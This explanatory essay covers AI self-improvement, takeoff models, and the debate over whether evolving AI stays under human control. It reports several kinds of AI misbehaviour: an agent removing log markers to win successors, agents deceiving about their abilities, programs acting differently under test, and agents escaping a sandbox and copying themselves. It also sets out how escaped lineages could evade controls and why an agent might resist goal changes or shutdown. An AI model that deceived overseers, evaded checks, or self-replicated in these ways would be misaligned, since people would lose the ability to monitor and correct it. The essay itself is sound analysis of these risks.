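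The paper reports declining safety in two closed systems, which supports the claim that safety can decline in such systems but can't establish that it always will. Its observations of Moltbook are weaker evidence because people could instruct the agents there, so the network wasn't isolated. The proposed decline doesn't require selection, because imperfect heredity would be enough to cause it even if every agent left the same number of successors.

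### Testing a lineage as well as an agent

Safety can decline even when every update passes a safety test. Suppose each update raises an agent's rate of harmful actions by half a percentage point, and the developers allow an increase of up to one point per update. Every update passes, but after 20 updates the rate is ten points higher.

Gong and colleagues therefore recommend testing individual versions, the change made by each update, the whole sequence of updates, and the lineage. Their lineage tests cover skills, training data and successor models as well as copies of the agent. Developers would record where each item came from and test its descendants for faults. They could measure how many descendants a fault reached, how many steps it spread from its source, and how long it took to appear.

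Deleting the source of a fault in a self-modifying system may not remove the fault. A coding agent might store a way around a permission check as a memory, turn it into a reusable skill, and then use that skill to generate training data. Deleting the memory would leave the skill and any model trained on the data. Gong and colleagues suggest planting a known fault in a test system, letting the system update itself, then removing the source and measuring what remains. After repairing the system, the developers would let it resume updating to see whether the fault came back.

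This would catch gradual and inherited changes that a test of the latest version might miss, but it has limits. Two descendants may share a fault because they met the same bad data, so a family tree alone can't prove inheritance. An agent may behave differently when it detects a test, as Ofria's programs did. Developers also can't know what proportion of the faults they have found, because they don't know the total. A fixed test makes old and new versions comparable but may miss new kinds of failure, while a new test may find a fault that was always there. Running the new test on saved versions helps to show whether the fault is new.

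Gong and colleagues offer a framework but no experiments of their own, so the lineage test's cost and detection rate are still unknown. Its results would also depend on what developers did after a failure. If they simply discarded the failed lineage and tried another, the test would become one more target of selection, as a held-out check does when it is used too often.

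## Whether self-improvement leads to a fast takeoff

If a fault takes 20 updates to spread through a lineage, developers have more than a year to notice it when each update takes a month, but less than a day when each takes an hour. Their time depends on whether better AI speeds up the next improvement. Economists have a simple growth model for this question, which works the same way whether the improvements come from evolution or deliberate design.

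### When each improvement speeds up the next

Let S be software performance, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let R be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. With both equal to 1 at the start,

S = R^r.

The exponent r is the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research doubles. The model also assumes that AI does all the research, so the speed of research is proportional to S.

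To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of performance therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the software doing that research is now twice as productive, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last and takes 0.71 times as long. The doublings take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the infinite series adds up to 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. If r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, so every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. The doublings then take 12, 16, 22 and 29 months, and progress keeps slowing even though AI does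 all the research.

Infinitely many doublings in 41 months can't happen. A chip performs a finite number of operations per second, and any task needs some minimum number of them, so software efficiency has a limit. As software nears that limit, r has to fall below 1 and eventually to zero.

Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, make a more realistic comparison:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes 12 months | Ten doublings, if the first takes 1 month |
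|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years | 4.5 years |

The starting speed of a takeoff matters as much as whether r exceeds 1, which discussions often treat as the dividing line. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, research accelerates for six years and institutions have time to react. Software becomes a thousand times better within a year if r is exactly 1 and the first doubling takes one month, even though research never accelerates. The model also doesn't convert software performance into intelligence. A thousandfold gain might mean a thousand times as many copies of the same researcher, which isn't obviously the same as a far more capable one.

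*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the speed of progress from whether progress is self-amplifying. It defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. Higher baseline productivity makes progress faster without changing this number, so rapid progress does not prove that the process is self-amplifying. A self-amplifying process can also be slow. If the number were 1.1 and each cycle took four months, the gain per cycle would take more than two years to double.

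Tom Cunningham and eight other economists avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Fully automated research wouldn't guarantee this, as the r = 0.7 row of the table shows, though some writers assume it would.

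The economists draw the quantities that affect one another as a graph and give each link an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 per cent change in another. Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on how strong these effects are around the feedback loop. In a note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, two of the economists say the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress would speed up as models become more capable. They call their own estimates of the elasticities very loose.

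### Estimates of r and the dispute over compute

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a kind of software has improved with how fast cumulative research on it has grown. If performance doubled every 12 months and cumulative research doubled every 17 months, r would be 17/12, or about 1.4.

That is close to the computer vision estimate that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from in a 2025 study for the research organisation Forethought. They adjusted it upward because better algorithms can make AI more capable as well as cheaper to train. They adjusted it downward because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, which would not be the case in a takeoff driven by software alone. Davidson's median estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

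A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned such ranges into forecasts. It assumed that AI able to automate AI research would at first make progress 2 to 32 times as fast, and that software would at that point be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from its limits. It repeatedly drew values from these ranges and calculated the outcomes. In about 60 per cent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 40 per cent it happened within four months. At least ten years of progress happened within one year in about 20 per cent of the simulations, and within four months in about 10 per cent.

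These percentages mostly follow from the ranges chosen. The follow-up treats each doubling of a parameter as equally likely, and on that scale about 58 per cent of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1, which is the source of its 60 per cent chance of acceleration. A range from 0.3 to 2.7 would have given about 45 per cent.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* objects that the estimates of r rest on weak data and misspecified models. Estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all put substantial probability on r being above 1, but they are very uncertain. One reason is that research effort and performance have both risen fairly smoothly, which makes it hard to distinguish a high r from a low r plus some other steady source of progress, such as more chips. The post concludes that targeted experiments would settle more than further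 analysis of old data.

Chips are also the subject of the main dispute about the model. AI researchers need compute to run experiments, and a million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. Economists describe such cases with the formula

speed of research = [a L^ρ + (1 − a) K^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where L is research labour, K is compute, a is the weight on labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Start with L and K both equal to 1 and then increase only L. When ρ is negative, speed can't rise above (1 − a)^(1/ρ) however large L becomes. With a = 0.5, this ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1, 4 when it is −0.5, and 32 when it is −0.2. When ρ is zero or positive, there is no ceiling.

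The dispute is largely about the size of ρ, and the data don't settle it. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in 2025 from a decade of figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of their analysis, labour and compute could replace each other well enough to avoid a ceiling, but they could not in a version that accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier.

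Eth and Davidson reply that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If a model of a given quality takes a tenth as much compute to train, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments on models of that quality. This argument assumes that small experiments are informative, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tested important innovations of the previous decade in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage grew with the amount of compute, so a research programme that could run only small experiments might have underrated it.

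### Yudkowsky and Hanson

People disagreed about takeoff before there was data on it. In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in a long series of posts on the blog they shared.

Yudkowsky argued that past growth rates are a poor guide to how fast a self-modifying AI would improve. Natural selection built better and better brains, but the brains did not redesign natural selection. Humans then accumulated tools, writing and science, which made them far more effective, but they still thought with brains they could not rewrite. At each stage, the process doing the improving stayed almost the same while its products changed. An AI that rewrites its own code is different because it is both the improver and the product. He expected such a system either to run out of improvements quickly or to improve explosively, since steady progress would require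 the returns on improvements to stay within a narrow range.

In the returns model, that middle course requires r to be exactly 1 if the doublings continue forever. Over only ten doublings, a much wider range of r values produces it. For example, if the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 1.2, the ten doublings take six years, and progress speeds up gradually without fizzling or exploding.

Hanson argued that Yudkowsky's concepts, such as "optimisation power" and "recursion", might pick out what matters, but that nobody had tested them on familiar cases where they could fail. He preferred concepts from the study of economic growth, which many researchers had checked against many cases. He thought improvement comes from a great many small innovations, most of them useful only in one area and spread across many people and firms. On this view, a project that found a better way to improve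 itself would still lack the other innovations and would have to trade for them. The two also disagreed about why Eurisko stalled. Hanson thought the program lacked knowledge, while Yudkowsky thought its design was too shallow.

Judging by the earlier shifts from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, Hanson thought that after the next one the world economy might double every week to month. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one system could leave everyone else behind.

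The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came from modest engineering changes, such as a better editing tool, which fits Hanson's view that progress comes from many small improvements. The transformer fits that view badly, because this one design accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. But it also spread to every major laboratory within a few years, as Hanson would expect of a good idea.

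Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* puts his case in a more testable form. It focuses on the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra thinking ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. This is close to what r measures for software, and Yudkowsky presents it as an open research problem.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the human lineage. Brains grew to more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's within a few million years, and their growth did not obviously slow, even though natural selection itself did not improve during that time. If each further gain in intelligence had required exponentially more selection, growth should have levelled off. Yudkowsky infers that returns to improving brains were not falling steeply, so a mind that used its growing intelligence to improve itself should do so at an accelerating rate.

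The inference depends on how strong selection was. Under constant selection pressure, R rises linearly, and S = R^r also rises linearly if r is 1 but curves upwards if r is higher. But the pressure for larger brains may have risen as language and social competition made intelligence more useful, and steady growth would then be compatible with an r below 1. Yudkowsky acknowledges this possibility. The inference also depends on the choice of scale, because brain volume is not a measure of intelligence. If doubling a brain's size multiplied its abilities by ten, the same fossils would imply much higher returns.

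### The human leap as a precedent

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a related argument in 2022. Human minds evolved to solve problems such as finding food and getting along with rivals, but people later used them to do physics and engineering. He expects an AI's abilities to generalise in a similar way at some point, quickly and across many fields, and calls this the "sharp left turn". He also argues that the AI's good behaviour would not generalise along with its abilities.

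Soares's argument for a fast takeoff depends on the human leap having come from a change in the mind that AI systems have not yet undergone. If such a threshold exists, smooth progress before it is not reassuring, because a chart of primate abilities would have given little warning of human abilities.

Quintin Pope disputes that human evolution is a precedent for a fast takeoff in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). Evolution adjusts only the genome, and only once per generation, while an animal's brain makes vastly more adjustments as it learns during its lifetime. For most of history, nearly all of that learning was lost when the animal died. Human culture let each generation start with what earlier ones had learned. On this account, the leap in human abilities came from ending that loss and didn't require a sudden improvement in brains. AI training has no comparable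 loss to end, because gradient descent adjusts the network directly at every step and the training data already contain much of what human culture has written down.

Pope's reply holds only if today's AI already has most of the benefit of cultural transmission. That is plausible for written knowledge but less clear for what agents learn on the job, much of which is lost when a session ends or stays in one agent's memory file. If a developer could reliably combine the lessons of thousands of agents and pass them on to the next model, that model might gain a lot at once. Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AI systems speed up AI research or seek out training data that gives them new abilities, but neither route relies on the comparison with evolution.

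In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives another reason why the human leap looks so sudden. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology or accumulate culture. Those abilities made little difference to how many offspring an animal had until the conditions were right, and then selection improved them rapidly. If they had been selected for from the start, they could have improved steadily over millions of years. AI developers deliberately select for useful abilities, so Christiano expects useful AI to improve fairly continuously, with weaker versions having visible effects before stronger ones arrive.

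His definition of a slow takeoff is still fast by historical standards. It requires the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His argument also depends on developers measuring and improving the ability that turns out to matter. They do this for coding, but there are few good tests of judgement about which research questions are worth asking. That judgement could lag behind and then improve late and quickly, as in Soares's scenario.

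None of these inferences can give a date or a rate, because all are drawn from a single event. They differ on what caused it, and each proposed cause has a different counterpart in AI. A missing feature of the mind, wasted learning and neglected selection could all have contributed.

### What happened in 2026

By 2026, laboratories had begun to measure directly how much AI systems contribute to AI development. In September, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

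The share of work that AI leads, 26 per cent, does not measure how much AI speeds up progress. If AI finished that share instantly and the rest went no faster, the whole would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. AI would have to lead 90 per cent of the work for a tenfold speed-up on the same terms. The calculation leaves out the help that AI gives with work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger.

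Extending the trend is also risky. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the work will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. An S-shaped curve through the two published figures would put the share above 90 per cent by February 2027. The two projections differ by months after only half a year of data, and either would be wrong if the remaining work is harder to automate.

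In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In September, it still reported no sustained twofold acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the August statement with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

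METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

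The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

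Epoch AI's own index had risen at a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Part of the difference comes from models the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Outsiders who wait for public releases may therefore notice an acceleration months late. An index measured in points also has no natural unit, so twice as many points a year need not mean that software performance doubles twice as often.

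METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI (its guess is about 80 per cent), though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. This acceleration still falls short of being self-sustaining, which would require progress to speed up without any growth in compute or staff.

Employees who used the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The gap between 12 and 2 could mean that research has hit a bottleneck or that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In the formula for labour and compute with equal weights, a twelvefold increase in research labour that only doubled the speed of research would imply a ρ of about −0.8, and more labour could then never raise the speed above about 2.3 times the original. If the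 true gain in labour was sixfold, the ceiling would be a little under 4 times the original. If it was threefold, ρ would be 1 and there would be no ceiling. The true gain for the period was probably well below 12, because the self-reports describe the newest model and the index covers a whole year.

Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier, according to Scientific American's coverage of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Thomas Kwa's analysis of what this implies for research considers the case in which everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If engineers had spent half their time coding, even instant coding could then only have doubled their output. An eightfold rise rules out that strict bottleneck, unless much of the extra code is wasted, but more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. One commenter on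 the analysis describes testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute, experiments or data over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as it received more information. Outsiders can't check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but thinks it is hard to say how much AI is contributing.

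METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

Doubling the pace of research turns ten years of progress into five, which is far short of a fast takeoff. The doubling still matters because it happened while people directed the research and AI mostly assisted them. The two economists writing for METR list several reasons an acceleration could end early, such as shortages of data and compute, or AI skills that improve only particular algorithms or only research itself. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

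### How little of this is evolution

Very little of this progress clearly comes from evolution in the strict sense, which requires competing variants. When an engineer asks Claude to write part of a training program, there is no population of variants, and the next model then learns by gradient descent. Anthropic's three unreleased models look more like successive versions than competing ones, so there may have been no selection among them.

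Some selection happens inside a laboratory. If a team tries 20 versions of a training recipe, keeps the best and makes it the starting point for the next 20, the recipe evolves through artificial selection. Automated loops such as AlphaEvolve do the same for pieces of code, though AlphaEvolve's effect on the training time of Google's Gemini models was small. No public figures show how much of the acceleration at Anthropic came from such searches and how much from AI that helped people write and debug code.

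The returns model doesn't depend on such a breakdown, so a fast takeoff could happen without evolution. A population of agents could also evolve for years without a fast takeoff. Evolution would contribute to a takeoff if searches among variants raised r, for example by finding research methods that lead to even better ones. The hyperagents' evolved improvement procedures are a small step in that direction, although their advantage mostly disappeared in a longer run.

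### Warnings and a waiting period

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a joint paper warning that the pace of AI development could become uncontrollable. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. The warning is harder to dismiss because some of them can see their companies' unpublished results. But extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't measure r or the effect of scarce compute, so it can't be used to predict how fast progress would be afterwards.

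*The MisAnthropic Statement*, from November, was more confrontational and accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its signatories include Soares and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, so a signature doesn't indicate much about how soon someone expects a takeoff. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) supports the statement and goes further, claiming that experts agree such a race will rapidly create uncontrollable systems. That overstates the agreement. Cunningham and his co-authors derive conditions under which acceleration would sustain itself but don't claim that AI has met them, and Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement could come soon but is not inevitable. The institute has stronger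 evidence when it cites the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, in which the company says it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that, by 1 December, Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next Claude model from November to January. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones.

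In the returns model, such a wait matters more when progress is faster. Suppose each doubling of performance needs a new model and research stops during the wait. The nine waits between ten doublings would then add about four months. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the ten doublings take 40 months without the waits, so the addition is small. If the first takes only a month, the waits would more than double the total, from 3.3 months to about 7.4. In practice, the older model would keep working during each wait, so the delay would be shorter. Anthropic's rule also doesn't bind any other company.

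## Whether AI evolution would stay under human control

Anthropic's 14-day wait protects people only while they can still decide which model helps build the next one. Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have debated whether people would keep that control as AI evolves.

### Why selection might favour selfish AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks set off the debate with his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. He concludes that future AI agents will have selfish tendencies, which will weaken human control and could lead to catastrophe.

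"Selfish" here describes an effect and doesn't require a motive. Suppose a firm runs two versions of an agent that manages its computers. One documents its work so staff can easily replace it. The other builds so much of the firm's software around itself that removing it would be expensive. The firm will tend to keep the second and copy it to new offices, even if neither agent has any concept of survival.

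Hendrycks expects competition to have this effect on a large scale. Companies that hand more decisions to AI would beat cautious rivals, and companies would copy whichever agents got results, including deceptive ones. Animals evolve to help one another mostly when the helper shares genes with those it helps or can expect something in return. Hendrycks thinks these conditions are unlikely to hold between people and AI that surpasses them, according to *The Selfish Machine?* by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich.

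In their April 2026 paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give another reason AI might escape human control, even while people choose what to copy. Farmers have selected animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect whether the animals can escape. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, which makes it better at deceiving people and escaping their control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

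If an agent copied itself to computers that its developers couldn't reach, and its copies differed in heritable ways, breeding would give way to an ecosystem. Such a lineage could do harm without human-level intelligence, just as the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that machines with bodies could be dangerous with only the intelligence of an animal, especially if they cooperated as ants do.

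### The comparison with drug resistance

Once AI was reproducing in the open, attempts to remove it would select among its variants. Müller and colleagues expect imperfect controls to favour variants that can get around them, just as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent have escaped. Each makes two successors and then shuts down, and defenders catch 60 per cent of the successors before they can reproduce. The population shrinks by a fifth each round and makes about 10,000 successors before it dies out. Now suppose 1 successor in 10,000 has a heritable change that lets defenders catch only 40 per cent of its kind. Its lineage can grow by a fifth each round, and there is about a 28 per cent chance that at least one such lineage will establish itself. If defenders catch 90 per cent of the ordinary successors, the population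 makes only about 2,500 successors and the chance falls to 8 per cent.

The research centre warns in its summary that any imperfect control will select for escape. Selection does push in that direction, but imperfect control can still succeed, as it did when people eradicated smallpox with a vaccine that didn't reach or protect everyone.

Even a good defence can fail if it starts too late. If defenders began when there were a million copies, 90 per cent control would still leave about 80 resistant lineages on average. Copies that doubled every hour would grow from 1,000 to a million in ten hours.

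### The case that AI is domesticated

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the conditions for evolution, which are variation, heredity and selection, but they deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness also requires blind selection, in which nobody uses foresight to choose which variants reproduce. Dog breeding meets the same three conditions, yet it has made many breeds meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing.

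Boudry and Friederich judge whether AI is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. People decided which GPT models to develop and release; GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. By this standard, current AI is domesticated. They don't equate domestication with safety, because an army could select AI for lethality, much as some breeders have selected dogs for fighting.

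Boudry and Friederich also draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, organisms inherit from a few parents, change in small steps and have no designer. AI developers borrow ideas from each other and make large, planned changes, so wild animals are a weaker guide to how AI would evolve. But Boudry and Friederich think foresight in choosing which changes to keep matters more than foresight in proposing them.

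Competition can also reward safety. Flying has become much safer while airlines have competed for passengers, partly because a crash can ruin an airline's reputation. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its developers understand less about how it works. Early plant breeders also worked without understanding heredity, and some of their potatoes were poisonous. But Boudry and Friederich don't think such ignorance by itself makes selection favour selfishness.

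*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., October 2026) describes an experiment in which people set all the rules but rewarded only one trait. Twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives with each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. When one went bankrupt, a script replaced it with an agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt. The agents didn't know these rules and received no feedback.

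In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy over ten runs rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost one unit. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, because the model does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps. One surviving prompt began, "You are a silent calculator". When the script replaced agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, so the rewording alone didn't cause the drop in accuracy.

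The first market supports Boudry and Friederich, since it produced the trait it rewarded. The second supports the concern about linked traits, because accuracy collapsed even though the market rewarded right and wrong answers equally. But researchers already knew that shorter working tends to mean worse arithmetic, and penalizing mistakes as well as tokens would probably have prevented much of the damage. Nobody has comparable measurements of how cognitive ability affects controllability, so developers can't yet correct for that link in the same way.

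In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which he later condensed into a letter to PNAS, Boudry doubts that AI becomes harder to control as it becomes more capable. Developers have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. But chess is a weak test, because skill at it doesn't help a program find security flaws or persuade its operator to grant it access. An agent selected for programming ability may learn to find security flaws as a by-product.

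Müller and colleagues also object that control of AI isn't centralised. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and different users may select for engagement, offensive capability or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs without a central plan, and their different preferences made the breeds diverge, so he thinks one selfish type is less likely to emerge everywhere.

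That answers the worry that all AI would become selfish, but releasing a single self-copying agent that could evolve could be enough to start an ecosystem. If each of 1,000 independent developers had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of releasing one, the chance of at least one release within a year would be 63 per cent. Boudry himself finds it plausible that someone will eventually release such an agent, by accident or on purpose.

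He doesn't expect this to end the world. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. In his view, escaped AI would become an existential threat only if a fast takeoff left defenders no time to respond.

The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while escaped AI needs people to maintain its power supply and chips, as a parasite needs its host. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several large animal species extinct, but points out that well-behaved AI would oppose escaped AI. The outcome would then depend largely on which side improves faster and whether the defending systems remain trustworthy as they improve.

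### Rare failures, deception and precaution

In a reply to Boudry's letter published in July 2026, Müller and colleagues argue that human-controlled breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge increasingly complex AI by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If an agent fails disastrously on one task in a million, a test of 100,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem, but the agent would fail about ten times over ten million tasks in actual use.

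Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This shows that people can shape behaviour without understanding its causes, but not that they can rule out a rare disaster. One dangerous dog can do only limited harm, and its littermates differ from it. A million copies of an AI agent, however, may all have the same fault and meet the conditions that trigger it on the same day.

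The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues warn that AI could use deception, whether it evolved or came from training, to gain leverage over people and thereby the means to reproduce. Boudry thinks that language models only appear deceptive, and that they do so because their training data contain so much human deceit. He argues that deception helps an animal's genes to spread, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He adds elsewhere that developers retrain models that seem deceptive, so deception reduces fitness.

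This reasonably describes a chatbot with fixed weights, but not a system that chooses parents by score. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine improved its chances of having successors by removing the markers in its logs. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. Although these agents changed individually, without selection among a population, they became deceptive about their abilities and won more contracts as a result. Retraining penalizes deception only when developers detect it.

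Boudry and Friederich also argue that an AI which hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so hidden motives can't explain how selfishness began. This is sound for deliberate scheming, but it doesn't cover traits that happen to fool a test, like those of the Avida programs that stopped copying themselves when they received the test's inputs. Evolution could build up such traits without any motive, although this would have to continue over many generations without developers noticing and reversing it.

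Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against irreversible harm. They want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. Boudry objects that delay also causes harm. He cites countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, even though Covid caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

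His objection works against a rule that considers only the worst outcome, since almost any important technology could conceivably cause a disaster. It has less force against the measure the biologists most want, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because people would lose little without such agents. Boudry supports that ban. The principle would matter more for sealed experiments such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which have clearer benefits and less obvious dangers.

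Both sides agree that blind evolution of AI in the open would be dangerous, that breeding AI under human control is different from this, and that the danger could arrive before AI matches human intelligence. They disagree about how close current systems are to escaping, whether breeding for intelligence erodes control, and whether defenders could contain any that escaped.

### Copying is not yet evolution

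Tests have shown that some existing AI systems can copy themselves to other computers. Copying alone isn't evolution, because selection requires differences between the copies. Boudry and Friederich cite most computer viruses as an example of things that multiply without a source of variation. Müller and colleagues agree that the copying in these tests is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it could open the way to an ecosystem.

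Self-modifying agents are closer to evolving than ordinary computer viruses are. If each copy keeps its own memory file and passes it on when it copies itself, the copies soon differ in heritable ways. Selection begins if some memories, such as a record of which servers have weak passwords, help an agent make more copies.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that containment can fail, and a reader of Boudry's essay cited it as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. But an escape starts an evolving lineage only if the escaped agents make copies that differ and pass those differences on to later copies.

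Domestic animals and plants have returned to the wild many times. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of such cases, notes that domestication can also leave organisms poorly suited to life there. AI developers may give their systems similar handicaps, such as dependence on specialised chips. But a coding agent's ordinary job involves finding files, installing software and repairing faults, all of which would help it survive outside its developer's servers.

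### Whether an advanced system would stop its own evolution

Evolution might also end because a sufficiently capable AI has reasons to stop it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running and to keep that goal unchanged. A successor with a different goal would probably do less to achieve the current one. The system would therefore try to prevent random changes to its goals and any internal competition that might alter them.

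Yudkowsky has argued that machines could make copying errors too rare for natural selection to act on. DNA copying is less accurate. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate of at most about one in ten billion DNA letters per copy, or roughly one mutation for every three copies of a human-sized genome. A computer can attach a checksum, a 256-bit code calculated from the whole file, and reject any copy that doesn't match it. Random damage would have about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing the check.

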